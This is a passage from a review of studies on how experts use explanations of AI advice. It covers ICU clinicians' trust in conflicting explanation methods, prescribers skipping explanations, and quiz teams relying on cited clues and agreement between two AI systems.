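Whether an explanation matches an expert's judgment can also depend on the method that produced it. Methods for finding the influential factors define influence differently, so two of them can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units examples of explanations for a tool's alerts. The tool warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient's condition may trigger the hospital's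 alarm. In one example, the first method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm as the main factor, while the second method omitted it. In the other, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently.

The conflict didn't much worry the 14 clinicians as long as the warning was correct. Six said accurate predictions matter more for trust than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then work out what was wrong with the patient. Twelve said they trust a tool more when it fits their own thinking. Three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one of them, a senior doctor, said information out of context could be enough to make a clinician less certain.

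This tolerance makes sense for a warning, because the right response is to examine the patient, whatever the reason for the warning. It would make less sense for a choice of drug, where a different reason might call for a different treatment. The opinions also concern two correct warnings, so they don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

Because the methods conflict, a doctor's trust may also depend partly on which one a tool uses, though Rahman and colleagues' interviews only hint at this. A hospital tool will normally show the reasons from one method. A doctor who trusts a prediction because those reasons match her own might have doubted it if the designers had chosen the other method, even though that choice doesn't affect whether the prediction is right.

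### Whether the expert uses the explanation

An explanation may reassure an expert even if she doesn't read it, but it can help her check the advice only if she does. In *Explainable Recommendation*, Naiseh, Althani and colleagues (2021) had 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs talk through their decisions. Some skipped the explanations, misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already believed. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote the team's later chemotherapy study as reporting that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them".

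These observations are more informative than a survey of preferences because they concern how prescribers made a decision. But 16 people are too few to establish how common each habit is. The habits could also be part of the reason explanations so often have little effect in experiments. If half of the doctors in a study skip the explanations, the average effect will be only half as large as the effect on the doctors who read them.

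Eight participants then helped to design remedies. *Explainable recommendation* includes among its principles adding friction, for example by making prescribers confirm a decision before it takes effect, and challenging habits by showing them recommendations that don't fit their previous experience. The design sessions did not show whether these remedies work. Friction takes time, and prescribers had given delay as one reason for skipping explanations. A similar remedy, asking for the expert's own judgement before showing the AI's, has had mixed results.

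The most detailed record of experts using explanations comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which reports two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team first agreed on an answer to a question. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Across 1,440 answers, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AI's answers to 81.7% afterwards.

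Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations players chose. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both. It correctly predicted whether the AI was right 74% of the time, compared with about 59% for always guessing that the AI was right. Players also switched away from wrong answers 12% more when explanations cited clues. In one round, a team dropped its own answer for a correct one because a player trusted the citation in the other explanation more.

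This is what supporters of explanations would hope for, because a player can check a cited clue against the question. But players were also drawn to signs of quality that are easy to fake. Quotation marks predicted their choice 70% of the time, although they were only a weak sign that the answer was right. The link between cited clues and players' choices was also not strong. Citing clues was one of eight qualities that a language model rated for the researchers, and these predicted the choices only 44% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. All of these are correlations, and an AI may be better able to cite the right clues when it can already answer the question.

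The tournaments also show how strongly experts respond to confirmation. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a team was confident of a wrong answer and at least one AI had the right one. The team failed to adopt the right answer in 17 of 21 cases when the other AI repeated its mistake, but in only 13 of 157 when neither AI supported the mistake. A doctor who looks to an explanation for support runs the same risk whenever the program shares her error.

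The explanations themselves seldom seem to have determined which answer players chose. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what players relied on when they changed an answer and had a real choice to make. The explanation appeared to be the basis for 30 of these 682 decisions. In more than half, the team adopted an answer that both AI systems gave, and in about a third, the players drew on their own knowledge. Explanations may have played a larger role than this, since a player may remember that an answer is right only after reading the reasons for it.
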